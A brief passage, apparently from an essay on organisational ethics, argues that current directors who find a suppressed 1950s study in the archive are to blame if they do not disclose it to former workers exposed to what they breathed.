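Organisations can outlive everyone who worked for them at the time of a warning. A firm's present directors are not to blame for their predecessors' decision to suppress a study in the 1950s, but they are if they find it in the archive and do not disclose it while former workers still do not know what they breathed.
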